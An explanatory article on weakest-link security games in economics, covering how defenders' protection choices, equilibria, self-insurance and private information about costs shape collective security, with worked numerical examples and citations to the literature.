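# Weakest-link security games when defenders are unsure of one another's protection

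## What is a weakest-link security game?

A weakest-link security game is a model in which several defenders, who may be people, firms or states, each choose how much to spend on protection. All of them are only as safe as the least protected one. The model is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists of security use it to explain why a group with good reason to protect itself may still leave a gap in its defences.

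The standard illustration is Anarchia, a low, round island that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in a 1983 article. Each owner builds the dike on one stretch of the coast. A 2012 blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game*, retells the story with four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. The sea stays out if all four build high, but if Carl builds low, water comes in over his stretch and covers Andy's land too, however high Andy has built.

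Building a dike higher than the lowest one therefore adds no protection. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks shows how this affects an owner who is more worried about the sea than the neighbour is. The worried owner would gladly pay for a tall dike, but after learning the neighbour's plans, builds only to the neighbour's height, or not at all if the neighbour builds nothing, because any extra height would only add cost.

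### The rule and its two relatives

Write e₁ for the protection that the first defender chooses, e₂ for the second and so on up to eₙ, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The weakest-link rule is then

security = min(e₁, ..., eₙ).

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, states the same rule for any public good, meaning a benefit that a whole community shares. Contributions to such goods sometimes add up, as economists had long assumed, and sometimes only the largest one counts.

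Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate all three possibilities with a medieval city. If the city is under siege and each family guards its own stretch of wall, its safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If champions settle the dispute by single combat, it depends only on the most valiant knight.

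A company network is a weakest-link case when one weak password can let an intruder into the whole system. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, illustrate total effort with an attacker who wants to slow down a file transfer on BitTorrent, where many machines send pieces of the file in parallel and the speed depends on all of them together. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, point out that intelligence agencies hunting for a terrorist plot are a best-shot case, because only one agency needs to uncover it.

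The rules reward very different spending. Take three defenders with protection of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and let one of them add 0.1. (Total effort appears as an average, to keep it on the scale from 0 to 1.)

| Rule | Group's security | At 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Lowest rises to 0.3 | Highest rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total effort | average | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
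| Best shot | maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Many real systems are mixtures. Anderson and Moore observe that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing it may depend on everyone's combined work. Hirshleifer also allowed for intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Weights of 1 on every contribution produce the sum, and a weight of 1 on the smallest and 0 on the rest produces the weakest link. If the weights decline gradually, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

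### When the minimum is a fair description

Treating the lowest protection level among the defenders as the protection they all get makes sense when an attacker can find the least protected way in and use it to reach everything else. Shared networks often meet both conditions. Grossklags and colleagues list familiar ways in (a weak password, an inconsistent security policy, malicious code on a single machine) and note that attackers can often build on that first foothold. If a breach harms only the defender who suffers it, defenders have different incentives and are playing a different game.

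The weakest-link rule sets everyone's security at the lowest individual level of protection. People easily confuse it with the rule for what engineers call a series system, which fails if any part fails. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a car whose engine works with probability 0.95 and whose transmission works with probability 0.99. If the two fail independently, the car runs with probability 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, the product of the two figures, while the minimum is 0.95. The gap is small with two parts, but with twenty independent parts at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.36 and the minimum is still 0.95.

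Some of the confusion between the product and minimum formulas is understandable, because they give the same result when each part scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. They differ only when probabilities replace the scores, and the correct result then depends on whether the failures are related. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, lists independence among the assumptions of the series model.

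In a storm, dike failures on Anarchia are related because one surge reaches every dike at the same height. If the lowest dike holds, the others do too, so the chance that the island stays dry is the chance that the lowest dike holds. The same rule applies when an intruder gets a single attempt and uses it on the weakest entry. But if an intruder tries every entry, with an independent chance of success at each, the chance that the group stays safe is the product of the chances that each entry holds. Since a product of probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them, the weakest-link rule gives the higher estimate of how safe a group is.

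Taking the minimum also removes any incentive to improve the better part. In the car, a perfect transmission would raise the whole from 0.94 to 0.95, but under the minimum the same improvement would achieve nothing.

Brooks raises a good objection to the island example itself. An owner can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inner border. On a square island split down the middle, each owner has two side-lengths of coast, and the inner border adds a third. An owner who pays for all three stays dry whatever the neighbour does. Protecting the two halves separately is wasteful, because it takes five side-lengths of dike (the neighbour can use the inner wall for free), while a shared outer dike takes four. But it means that the lowest dike no longer determines everyone's protection. Similarly, a firm on a network could wall off its own systems from its partners' systems, and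 where that is cheap, the weakest-link game is the wrong model.

### The payoff

To say what a defender will do, one needs costs and losses as well as the rule. In the model of Grossklags and colleagues, an attack arrives with probability p, a successful attack costs each defender L, and protection costs b per unit. Their full formula also has terms for starting wealth and for self-insurance, which is spending, such as on backups, that reduces only the spender's own loss after a breach. Without those terms, the expected payoff of defender i is

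Uᵢ = −pL(1 − min(e₁, ..., eₙ)) − b·eᵢ.

The first part is the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack times the damage times the share of attacks that get through. This loss depends on the lowest level of protection in the group. The second part is what the defender spends on its own protection, which doesn't depend on anyone else.

Suppose the probability of an attack, p, is 0.5, the loss from a successful attack, L, is 100, and the cost of full protection, b, is 20. Defender A chooses protection of 0.8 and defender B chooses 0.4. The minimum is 0.4, so 60% of attacks get through and each defender expects to lose 0.5 × 100 × 0.6 = 30. A also pays 16 for protection, for a payoff of −46, while B pays 8, for a payoff of −38. A does worse by 8, the cost of its extra 0.4 of protection, and could cut back to 0.4 without letting more attacks through.

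B could also close the gap by moving up to 0.8. The expected loss would then fall to 10, and each would pay 16 and end at −26, which is better for both.

These numbers assume, as Grossklags and colleagues do, that all defenders have the same unit cost, that each has a single decision-maker, and that they all choose at the same time. The last assumption matters most because it means nobody can look at the other dikes before building. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two players whose costs and benefits may differ, and has the chance of success rise with protection along a curve rather than the straight line in the formula above.

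### Equilibrium and coordination failure

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no defender gains by changing its own choice alone. In the example, 0.8 and 0.4 is not an equilibrium, because A would do better to cut back. But 0.4 and 0.4 is one, because a defender who goes higher alone pays more without raising the minimum, and a defender who drops by 0.1 saves 2 on protection but adds 5 to the expected loss. The same reasoning holds at any level the two share, including 0.8. Varian also finds a range of equilibria.

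In the smallest version of the game, two players each choose whether to contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Brooks reproduces this version from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1 | −1 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the payoffs of the player choosing the row. In equilibrium, both players contribute, neither does, or each contributes with probability one half. When the other player contributes with probability one half, contributing yields 1 or −1 with equal chance, which averages to 0, the same as staying out. So in this game a player should contribute only when the other seems more likely than not to contribute.

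When defenders' efforts add up, one defender can do less and rely on the others. Brooks notes that the weakest-link rule removes this temptation to free ride, because an owner who builds no dike gets flooded along with everyone else. Under this rule, willing defenders hold back when they doubt that the others will protect themselves.

Coordination failure occurs when a group settles on an equilibrium that is worse for every member than another available one. For example, two players fail to coordinate if both stay out and earn 0 when they could each have earned 1. "Coordinate" can mean that everyone picks the same level or that everyone picks a high level. Under the first meaning, a group stuck at the lowest level would count as perfectly coordinated. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) note this ambiguity in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* and adopt the high-level meaning.

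In most experiments with more than three players, groups have not reached the good equilibrium. Hirshleifer thought they would, which is somewhat plausible because everyone prefers that equilibrium and nobody can gain by leaving it.

### What a defender may not know

Andy, on the island, may be in the dark about Carl in two quite different ways, and about the sea in another.

Andy may not know what a dike costs Carl, or how much Carl stands to lose in a flood. Game theorists call this private information. Each defender knows its own cost or loss, but only the probability distribution of the others'. With complete information, everyone knows everyone's costs and losses.

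With private information, a defender needs a plan for each cost it might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such plans, one per defender, in which each plan maximises its owner's expected payoff given the others' plans. With p still at 0.5 and L at 100, suppose that each of two defenders has a unit cost of 20 with probability three quarters and 60 with probability one quarter. Full protection can save a defender at most 50, so a defender with a cost of 60 never buys any. Consider the plan "protect fully at a cost of 20, and not at all at 60". If B follows it and A has a cost of 20, A pays 20 for full protection and still faces an expected loss of 50 if B's cost is 60, which has probability one quarter. A's expected payoff is then −32.5, compared with −50 for doing nothing. A therefore does best to follow the plan too, and the pair of plans is an equilibrium.

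It is also an equilibrium for every player never to protect, whatever the cost, since nobody gains by being the only one with a dike. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link game in which players know only their own costs. They too find several equilibria, even when the players are identical before they learn their costs.

Now suppose that Carl publishes his full accounts. Andy still does not know what Carl will build. This doubt about what others will choose is called strategic uncertainty, and it can remain even when all costs and losses are common knowledge. Cartwright and colleagues link it to group size, since a player who has to guess more people's choices should expect a lower minimum. If each of the other owners independently builds high with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 0.9 with one other owner,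 0.73 with three and 0.39 with nine.

Threshold uncertainty is doubt about how much protection is needed to stop the attack. If everyone knew that the surge would reach exactly two metres, a dike of 1.9 metres would be useless and one of 2.5 metres would be higher than necessary. The basic payoff has no such threshold, because each bit of added protection at the lowest point stops a few more attacks. The formula can be read as saying that the surge is equally likely to reach any height between 0 and 1, so it tops a lowest dike of height e with probability 1 − e. On that reading, the defenders are already unsure how strong the attack will be, though they all agree on the odds. Andy might learn how high the water will come from a better weather forecast, but not from Carl's accounts or Carl's promise to build.

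## How much do defenders invest when everyone's costs are known?

Suppose Carl, Andy, Babs and Dawn all publish their accounts. The owners still build at the same time, but they now have complete information, so we can work out exactly which outcomes are stable.

### The range of equilibria

Each defender's best choice depends on m, the lowest protection among the others. Any protection above m is wasted, while each unit up to m saves pL and costs b. The defender therefore does best to match m if pL is greater than b, and to spend nothing if pL is less than b.

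With the straight-line payoff used so far, the last unit of protection is worth as much as the first, so a defender wants either complete protection or none. Along Varian's curve, by contrast, each extra unit stops fewer additional attacks than the one before. Write S(e) for the share of attacks that fail when the lowest protection is e. A defender who could set the level for the whole group, while paying only its own costs, would raise it until the next unit saved just what it cost:

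pL · S′(e) = b,

where S′ is the slope of the curve. Call the solution the defender's preferred level. It rises with pL/b, which is the defender's benefit-cost ratio.

Varian gives no numbers, so this example uses the curve S(e) = 2e − e², whose slope is 2 − 2e. Defenders A and B both have pL = 100, but protection costs A 20 per unit and B 80. A's preferred level is then 0.9 and B's is 0.6. Each will match the other up to its own preferred level.

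A shared level of 0.7 is not an equilibrium, because B would cut back to 0.6. As before, unequal levels are not equilibria either. Every shared level from 0 to 0.6 is an equilibrium, because neither defender gains by changing its level alone. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that, for any number of defenders and a much wider class of preferences, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero to the lowest preferred level in the group.

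| Shared level | Attacks that fail | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| 0.3 | 51% | −55 | −73 | −128 |
| 0.6 | 84% | −28 | −64 | −92 |
| 0.75 | 94% | −21.25 | −66.25 | −87.5 |
| 0.9 | 99% | −19 | −73 | −92 |

Both defenders do better with each step from 0 up to 0.6, so 0.6 is the best equilibrium for both. A would like to go above 0.6, but B would not. The highest equilibrium therefore depends only on B, the defender with the lower benefit-cost ratio. If A's losses were ten times as large, the highest equilibrium would still be 0.6.

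### The best equilibrium and the social optimum

The social optimum is the level that makes the sum of everyone's payoffs as large as possible. In the example it is 0.75. Varian finds it by comparing the group's total cost of one more unit with the group's total benefit, which gives

S′(e) = (sum of all b) / (sum of all pL).

Here the right-hand side is 100/200, or 0.5, which is between A's ratio of cost to benefit (0.2) and B's (0.8), so the optimum lies between their preferred levels. Raising the level from 0.6 to 0.75 would leave A better off by 6.75 and B worse off by 2.25. A could compensate B and still come out ahead, but the basic game has no payments between defenders.

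The gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum can be much wider. Brooks describes an owner for whom even the first bit of dike costs more than it is worth. In the example, this happens when B's unit cost reaches 200. B then builds nothing, A has no reason to build, and zero is the only equilibrium. The social optimum is 0.45, which would raise the pair's total payoff from −200 to −159.5.

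This gap disappears when defenders are identical. Raising the minimum by one unit costs a group of n defenders nb and saves it n · pL · S′(e). The n cancels, leaving the comparison each defender makes alone. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is therefore also the social optimum, however large the group.

Group size matters when costs differ, because investment in the best equilibrium depends on the highest cost in the group, while the social optimum depends on the average cost. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. Suppose every defender has pL = 100 and a unit cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With two defenders, the highest cost averages 67 and investment in the best equilibrium averages 0.67. With nine, the highest cost averages 90 and investment averages 0.55. The socially optimal investment averages 0.75 in both cases.

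A group can therefore end up with too little protection because its members fail to coordinate, or because they are so unequal that even the highest equilibrium is too low. Better coordination can fix only the first problem.

### Why free riding is weaker than under the other rules

Free riding doesn't pay under the weakest-link rule, since whoever skimps gets flooded too. Under the other two rules it can pay very well.

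If the efforts of A and B add up, with the same curve and costs, A wants a total of 0.9 and B wants only 0.6. In the only equilibrium, A supplies all 0.9 and B supplies nothing, giving A a payoff of −19 and B a payoff of −1. Varian finds that whenever benefit-cost ratios differ, the defender with the highest ratio supplies all the effort. This may be the wrong defender, since someone with a great deal at stake can have the highest ratio even when someone else could supply it more cheaply.

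Total effort also falls short of the optimum, which is 0.95 in the example, because the defender who exerts effort ignores the benefit to the others. When defenders are identical, the shortfall grows as more of them join, because total effort in equilibrium stays the same while the socially optimal total rises.

Grossklags and colleagues get a starker result in *Secure or Insure?*, where security is the average of everyone's protection and payoffs are linear. One defender's extra unit raises the average by only 1/n, so protecting is worthwhile for that defender only if pL exceeds n times b. With pL = 10 and b = 2, a defender in a group of ten would spend 2 to reduce its own expected loss by 1. Nobody protects, even though each unit would reduce the group's total expected loss by 10. Under the weakest-link rule, full protection remains an equilibrium as long as pL exceeds b, however many defenders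 there are.

Under best shot, one defender's protection makes everyone else's redundant. Varian concludes that only the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. That is one equilibrium in the example, with A protecting at 0.9 and B at 0. In another, B protects at 0.6 and A does nothing, even though protection costs B four times as much. A would have to spend 18 to reduce its expected loss from 16 to 1, so it does not invest.

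*Secure or Insure?* reports that identical defenders have no protection equilibrium under best shot, arguing that if they all adjust at the same moment, they all start protecting and then all stop. This argument is about how defenders would reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium still exists in which one defender protects fully and the rest do nothing, since the protector would lose by stopping and the others would lose by joining in. However, the defenders have no way to settle which of them will protect.

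Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expect the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But less free riding does not mean more security. With the same two defenders, equilibrium security is at most 0.6 under weakest link, but it is 0.9 when their efforts are added together. Even the social optimum is lower under weakest link (0.75 against 0.95), because every defender has to pay for each increase, including the one with higher costs.

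### Adding self-insurance

So far the only thing to buy has been protection. A firm that doubts its partners can also spend on backups, which work no matter what the partners do. Grossklags and colleagues let each defender choose a level of self-insurance s between 0 and 1, at a cost of d per unit. With their straight-line payoff, defender i expects

Uᵢ = −pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − min(e₁, ..., eₙ)) − b·eᵢ − d·sᵢ.

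A defender with full self-insurance loses nothing in a breach, so it has no reason to pay for protection too. Partial self-insurance is never better than both extremes, because the payoff changes along a straight line as s rises. If pL exceeds b, two options are left when the others' lowest protection is m:

- match m and buy no self-insurance, for a payoff of −pL + (pL − b)m
- buy full self-insurance and no protection, for a payoff of −d.

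Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, a working paper with fuller derivations, compare the two. Protecting is better only if

m > (pL − d) / (pL − b).

Take pL = 10, b = 2 and d = 4. The cut-off is 6/8, or 0.75.

| Lowest protection among the others | Payoff from matching it | Payoff from self-insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 |
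| 0.9 | −2.8 | −4 |
| 0.75 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −6 | −4 |
| 0 | −10 | −4 |

Without self-insurance, any shared protection level from 0 to 1 would be an equilibrium, but self-insurance rules out those below 0.75. At 0.5, for example, a defender does better to drop protection and pay 4 for backups. The group's minimum protection then falls to zero, so everyone else is better off insuring too.

The remaining equilibria are every shared protection level from 0.75 to 1 and the outcome in which everyone self-insures and nobody protects. *Secure or Insure?* describes the choice between them as depending on where defenders start. They keep protecting if they start above the cut-off and insure if they start below it. That is a reasonable account of a group that adjusts over time. But when people play only once, they have no earlier level to start from, and both outcomes are equilibria at the same costs.

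Cheaper backups raise the cut-off, and cheaper protection lowers it. A more dangerous attack also raises the cut-off, making shared protection harder to sustain, because the attacks that still get through do more damage while full self-insurance costs the same as before. If pL rises from 10 to 20 while b and d stay the same, the cut-off goes up from 0.75 to 0.89, and at pL = 100 it is 0.98. This effect depends on d staying fixed. If backups and protection both became more expensive in proportion to the loss, the cut-off would not change.

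The full set of cases for identical defenders is short.

| Costs | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| b and d both above pL | Nobody spends anything |
| d below both b and pL | Everyone self-insures |
| b below d, and d below pL | Everyone self-insures, or all protect at a shared level between the cut-off and 1 |
| b below pL, and pL below d | All protect at any shared level from 0 to 1 |

If b and d are equal and both below pL, the cut-off is exactly 1, so protection has to be complete to survive.

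The best choice for the group as a whole is the cheapest of the three options. At pL = 10, b = 2 and d = 4, full protection costs each defender 2, self-insurance costs 4, and doing nothing costs 10. Grossklags and colleagues see some benefit in self-insurance because it gives defenders an alternative to a protection equilibrium that may not last. In this example, it removes only equilibria that leave each defender worse off than paying 4 to self-insure. But a group that could have had full protection for 2 each may choose self-insurance as the safe option, paying 4 each and having no protection against attack.

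### Unequal costs and losses

Defenders are rarely identical. Some run old systems that are expensive to secure, and some can restore their data overnight. In the 2008 companion paper *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang give each defender its own attack probability, loss and costs, so each has its own cut-off. Shared protection can be sustained only if its level is above the highest cut-off in the group.

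Suppose three defenders all have pL = 10 and b = 2, but self-insurance costs them 8, 4 and 3. Their cut-offs are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.875. At a shared protection level of 0.8, the first two would keep protecting, but the third would stop because 0.8 is below its cut-off, and the minimum would fall to zero.

A defender whose self-insurance is cheaper than its protection prefers insuring to protecting, however much the others protect. If a fourth defender joins with b = 5 and d = 4, the group therefore has no equilibrium with any protection. The three original members, who would each have paid 2 for complete safety, now pay 8, 4 and 3 for backups.

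A defender whose backups cost more than the expected loss fares worst. With d = 12 and pL = 10, it wouldn't buy self-insurance even if nobody protected. It is the only defender in the group without a cut-off, so it would protect at any level the others chose. But if another defender relies on cheap backups instead of protecting, the minimum falls to zero and this defender bears the full expected loss of 10.

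The risk grows with group size, as it does with Varian's highest-cost defender. If each member independently has a 5% chance of finding self-insurance cheaper than protection, the chance that a group has no such member is 60% for a group of ten and 8% for a group of fifty. Grossklags and colleagues therefore expect protection equilibria to become rarer as networks grow.

Inequality between defenders can improve protection under best shot, as the same paper points out, because a defender with unusually large losses or low costs may be the only one with a reason to invest when the others don't. Identical defenders have no such difference to indicate who should invest. Under the weakest-link rule, protection requires everyone to invest, so differences only add reasons why someone might not.

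### What remains open

The identical defenders in the earlier example have pL = 10, b = 2 and d = 4. Each knows that full protection costs 2 and self-insurance costs 4, and knows that the others know this too. Everyone protecting fully is an equilibrium, and so is everyone self-insuring.

Like Hirshleifer, Varian expects defenders to reach the best equilibrium. He also shows that, without self-insurance, the best equilibrium is the only one left if two defenders move in turn. In the earlier example, if A goes first, it chooses 0.6 because it knows that B will match it up to 0.6 and no further. If B goes first, it chooses 0.6 and A matches it.

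When defenders choose at the same time, there is less reason to expect the best equilibrium. Larger groups in experiments have mostly failed to reach it, and theory gives another reason for doubt. Cornes and Hartley study rules under which the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count a little. Such a game has only one equilibrium, and as the rule gets closer to a strict minimum, that equilibrium typically approaches a point below the highest weakest-link equilibrium. A defender who knows every cost can work out the highest level the group could sustain, but the right amount to spend still depends on what the others are expected to spend.

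## How does not knowing others' costs change investment?

Suppose the owners on Anarchia stop publishing their accounts. Each owner still knows what their own dike will cost and what dikes tend to cost, but not what another owner's dike, such as Carl's, will cost.

The two-cost example from earlier shows how this uncertainty can discourage investment. Full protection saves a defender 50 and costs it 20 with probability three quarters and 60 otherwise. Only defenders with a cost of 20 protect, and they benefit only if everyone else's cost is also 20. With one other defender, the probability of that is 0.75, so full protection has an expected benefit of 37.5, which is above its cost of 20. With three others, the probability is 0.42 and the expected benefit is 21, barely above the cost. With four others, the expected benefit is 16, so the defender does not protect.

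So nobody in a group of five protects. About a quarter of the time, all five could have had complete safety for 20 each, but none of them knows that the others' costs are also 20.

### When an extra unit pays

Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study the general case, in which costs can take any value in a range and defenders can choose any level of protection. They had worked out the derivation in a 2011 draft, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, which opens with two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. The enemy will go to the least guarded source but may then strike either country. Each country has its own intelligence about the threat and its own competing uses for the money.

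In the model, each of n defenders independently draws a unit cost b from the same distribution, where F(b) is the probability that a defender's cost is below b. Each defender sees only its own cost, and then all choose protection at the same time. The lowest level chosen, G, is worth v(G) to every defender. In the earlier notation, v(G) is pL · S(G), the expected loss that protection prevents. As on Varian's curve, the slope v′ falls as G rises.

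Suppose a defender already at level e considers adding a little more. It pays b per unit for certain. It gains v′(e) per unit only if every other defender provides at least as much, because otherwise someone else's level is the minimum. The addition therefore pays only if

v′(e) · Pr(all others provide at least e) ≥ b.

The probability depends on the others' plans. In equilibrium a defender with a lower cost never provides less than one with a higher cost, so a plan either slopes down as cost rises or stays flat. Where all defenders follow the same strictly decreasing plan e(b), the others provide at least e(b) exactly when their costs are no higher than b. The probability of that is H(b) = F(b)ⁿ⁻¹, one factor for each of the others. A defender adds protection until the expected gain just covers the cost:

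v′(e(b)) · H(b) = b.

Dividing by H(b) gives v′(e(b)) = b / H(b). With known costs, a defender's preferred level solves v′(e) = b, so not knowing the others' costs affects a defender's investment in the same way as a higher cost of its own. For example, if there is an even chance that the others will match a unit, the defender invests as if that unit cost twice as much.

The chance that the others match a defender's investment is H(b) when the defenders' costs are independent. If they all buy from one supplier, a defender who gets a low price can guess that the others got it too, and the chance is higher than H(b).

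### Two defenders, then three

Let v(G) = G − G²/2, the curve from the earlier examples with pL set to 0.5. Its slope is 1 − G, so a defender with cost b prefers the level 1 − b. Let costs run from 0 to 1 with F(b) = √b, so that low costs are more common than high ones. Half of all defenders then have a cost below 0.25, and the average cost is 1/3.

If two defenders know each other's costs, the best equilibrium is the security level preferred by the defender with the higher cost. Both costs are below b with probability √b × √b = b, so the higher cost is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. Expected security is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

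If each knows only its own cost, H(b) = √b. The investment condition becomes

1 − e = b / √b = √b, so e(b) = 1 − √b.

| Own cost | Preferred level | Chance that the other's cost is lower | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Not knowing others' costs reduces investment most for a defender with a cost of 0.25, who cuts protection from 0.75 to 0.5. The cut is smaller at a cost of 0.04 because the defender has very little to lose by building high, even though only one potential partner in five would build as high. It is also smaller at a cost of 0.81, where the defender wants little protection to begin with and is almost sure that a partner will match it.

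The higher-cost defender again provides the minimum, which is now 1 minus the square root of the higher cost. The square root of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 averages 2/3, so expected security falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

With a third defender, H(b) = √b × √b = b. The condition becomes 1 − e = b / b = 1, so e is zero at every cost. If the costs were known, expected security would be 0.4, because the highest of the three costs averages 0.6.

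Even a defender who can protect itself almost for free builds no protection. Suppose that some defenders do build, and that 0.5 is the highest cost at which anyone does. A defender with that cost benefits only if both of the others have costs of 0.5 or less, which has probability 0.5. The first unit of protection is worth at most 1, so the expected gain is less than 0.5 per unit, against a cost of 0.5, and this defender drops out. If the highest cost is then 0.4, the chance that both of the others build also falls to 0.4, so a defender with that cost drops out too, and the same reasoning applies at every cost, however low.

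| Defenders | Social optimum | Best equilibrium, costs known | Best equilibrium, costs private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The entries are expected levels of security. As long as the plan is strictly decreasing, there is a short formula for the last column. Expected security is 1 minus the average of b/H(b), taken over the highest cost in the group. The highest cost has density n · F(b)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(b), where f is the density of a single cost, and H(b) is also F(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the two powers cancel and leave

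expected security = 1 − n × (average cost).

Each additional defender therefore lowers expected security by the average cost. If the average cost is 0.2, as when F(b) is the fourth root of b, expected security falls from 0.6 with two defenders to 0.4 with three, 0.2 with four and 0 with five. If the five defenders knew one another's costs, expected security would be 0.44.

These effects are strongest under a strict minimum rule, because protection that nobody matches is worth nothing. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models two regions that do not know each other's costs of keeping invasive species out. In that model, protection above the lower level still helps, but with diminishing returns. A milder rule does not necessarily lead to more protection, however. Barbieri (2017), in *Voluntary public good provision with private information using order statistics*, considers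 rules ranging from best shot to weakest link. He finds that provision increases as efforts become harder to substitute for one another, provided that the marginal cost of effort rises fast enough. The examples here assume a constant marginal cost.

### The other equilibria

Zero investment at every cost is always an equilibrium, as it was in the two-cost game. Many other equilibria lie between zero and the plan 1 − √b. For example, two defenders could follow that plan but cap their investment at 0.5. A defender with a cost of 0.04 would then stop at 0.5, because the other would never invest more. Expected security would be 0.29 instead of 0.33.

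In all of these equilibria, every defender follows the same plan. Identical defenders need not do so. Under best shot, for example, one protects and the rest rely on it.

Defenders A and B can't follow different investment plans here. Suppose A builds to some level e only if its cost is at most 0.2, while B does so at any cost up to 0.4. B is then more likely to reach e, so A's return on the last unit is higher than B's. But each defender's cutoff is the cost that equals its return on that unit, so A's return would have to be 0.2 and B's 0.4, which is a contradiction. This argument requires A and B to draw their costs from the same distribution, and it covers only the sloping parts of their plans. The draft rules out differences on the flat parts separately.

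Once a defender knows its own cost, it expects at least as high a payoff from the equilibrium with the highest plan as from any of the others, whatever that cost is. Barbieri and Malueg make their comparisons at this equilibrium. This choice favors the defenders, because nothing in the model guarantees that they will reach it. In the three-defender example, the only equilibrium is zero investment, so the group would stay unprotected even if its members fully trusted one another to pick the best equilibrium.

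### Regular distributions

A plan can slope down only where b/H(b) rises with b. Barbieri and Malueg call the distribution regular if b/H(b) rises over the whole range of costs. Loosely, this means that a defender's chance of being matched must rise proportionally less than its cost. The distribution √b is regular with two defenders, because b/√b rises, but not with three, because b/H(b) is then 1 throughout. Adding defenders always makes regularity harder to satisfy, since H(b) then rises more steeply.

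When the cost distribution is not regular, as is usual in practice, defenders with different costs bunch at one level of protection. If the lowest possible cost is above zero and no single cost has positive probability, a defender with nearly the lowest cost is almost certain that everyone else's cost is higher. It can't expect the others to match a level that only the lowest-cost defenders would choose, so it chooses a lower level that defenders with somewhat higher costs will also provide.

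Defenders can also bunch at a level above zero. In the earlier illustration of group size, every defender had pL = 100 and a unit cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With the same curve S(e) = 2e − e², a defender with a unit cost of 100 prefers a level of 0.5. With private information, the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.5, whatever their costs and however many of them there are. Dropping below 0.5 would add at least as much to any defender's losses as it saved in protection costs. Defenders with lower costs don't go higher as a group because whichever of them had the highest cost would find the chance that everyone else matched the higher level too small to justify the extra spending.

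| Defenders | Best equilibrium, costs known | Best equilibrium, costs private |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Private information does much less harm here, and hardly any in the larger group, because everyone knows that even a defender with the highest possible cost wants protection of 0.5. In the three-defender collapse, a defender might have a cost of 1 and want no protection at all. A group can always sustain the level that a member with the highest possible cost would choose, so if rare but very high costs are the problem, ruling them out helps even when nobody in the group has one.

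### When one defender's costs get worse

If defenders A and B know each other's costs, a high cost for B affects A's investment only when it is higher than A's own. When costs are private, A has to choose its investment without knowing B's cost, so the possibility that B's cost is high affects A's choice even if it turns out to be low.

Go back to two defenders with F(b) = √b and expected security of 1/3. Suppose that B's cost becomes equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that its average rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A's distribution stays the same. Each defender now has its own investment condition, using the other's plan and the other's distribution, and solving the two together gives

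A: e(b) = 1 − b^(1/4)  B: e(b) = 1 − b^(1/3).

At level 0.5, for example, A now provides protection at costs up to 0.0625 and B at costs up to 0.125. Each cutoff equals the slope, 0.5, times the chance that the other defender's cost is at or below its own cutoff. B's chance is 0.125, which gives A's cutoff of 0.0625, and A's chance is 0.25, which gives B's cutoff of 0.125. Before the change, both would have provided that level at any cost up to 0.25.

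| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's level at a cost of 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B's level at a cost of 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Expected security, costs private | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Expected security, costs known | 0.50 | 0.40 |

B's costs have worsened, which makes B a worse partner, so A invests less. B then invests less because A does. At any given cost, A cuts back more than B, because B still has the better partner. Expected security falls by half, whereas it would fall by a fifth if both knew each other's costs.

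Barbieri and Malueg prove that an improvement in even one player's cost distribution benefits everyone. For example, two defenders whose costs are both equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 invest nothing. If one defender's cost distribution improves to F(b) = √b, which makes low costs more likely, expected security rises from 0 to 0.17 for both. This result is part of their case for transferring technology to high-cost members.

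### When costs become more spread out

Barbieri and Malueg find that a riskier cost distribution, meaning one with the same average but more spread, can make defenders better or worse off. Defenders therefore don't always do better when they are more alike, even though the highest cost in the group does the most harm.

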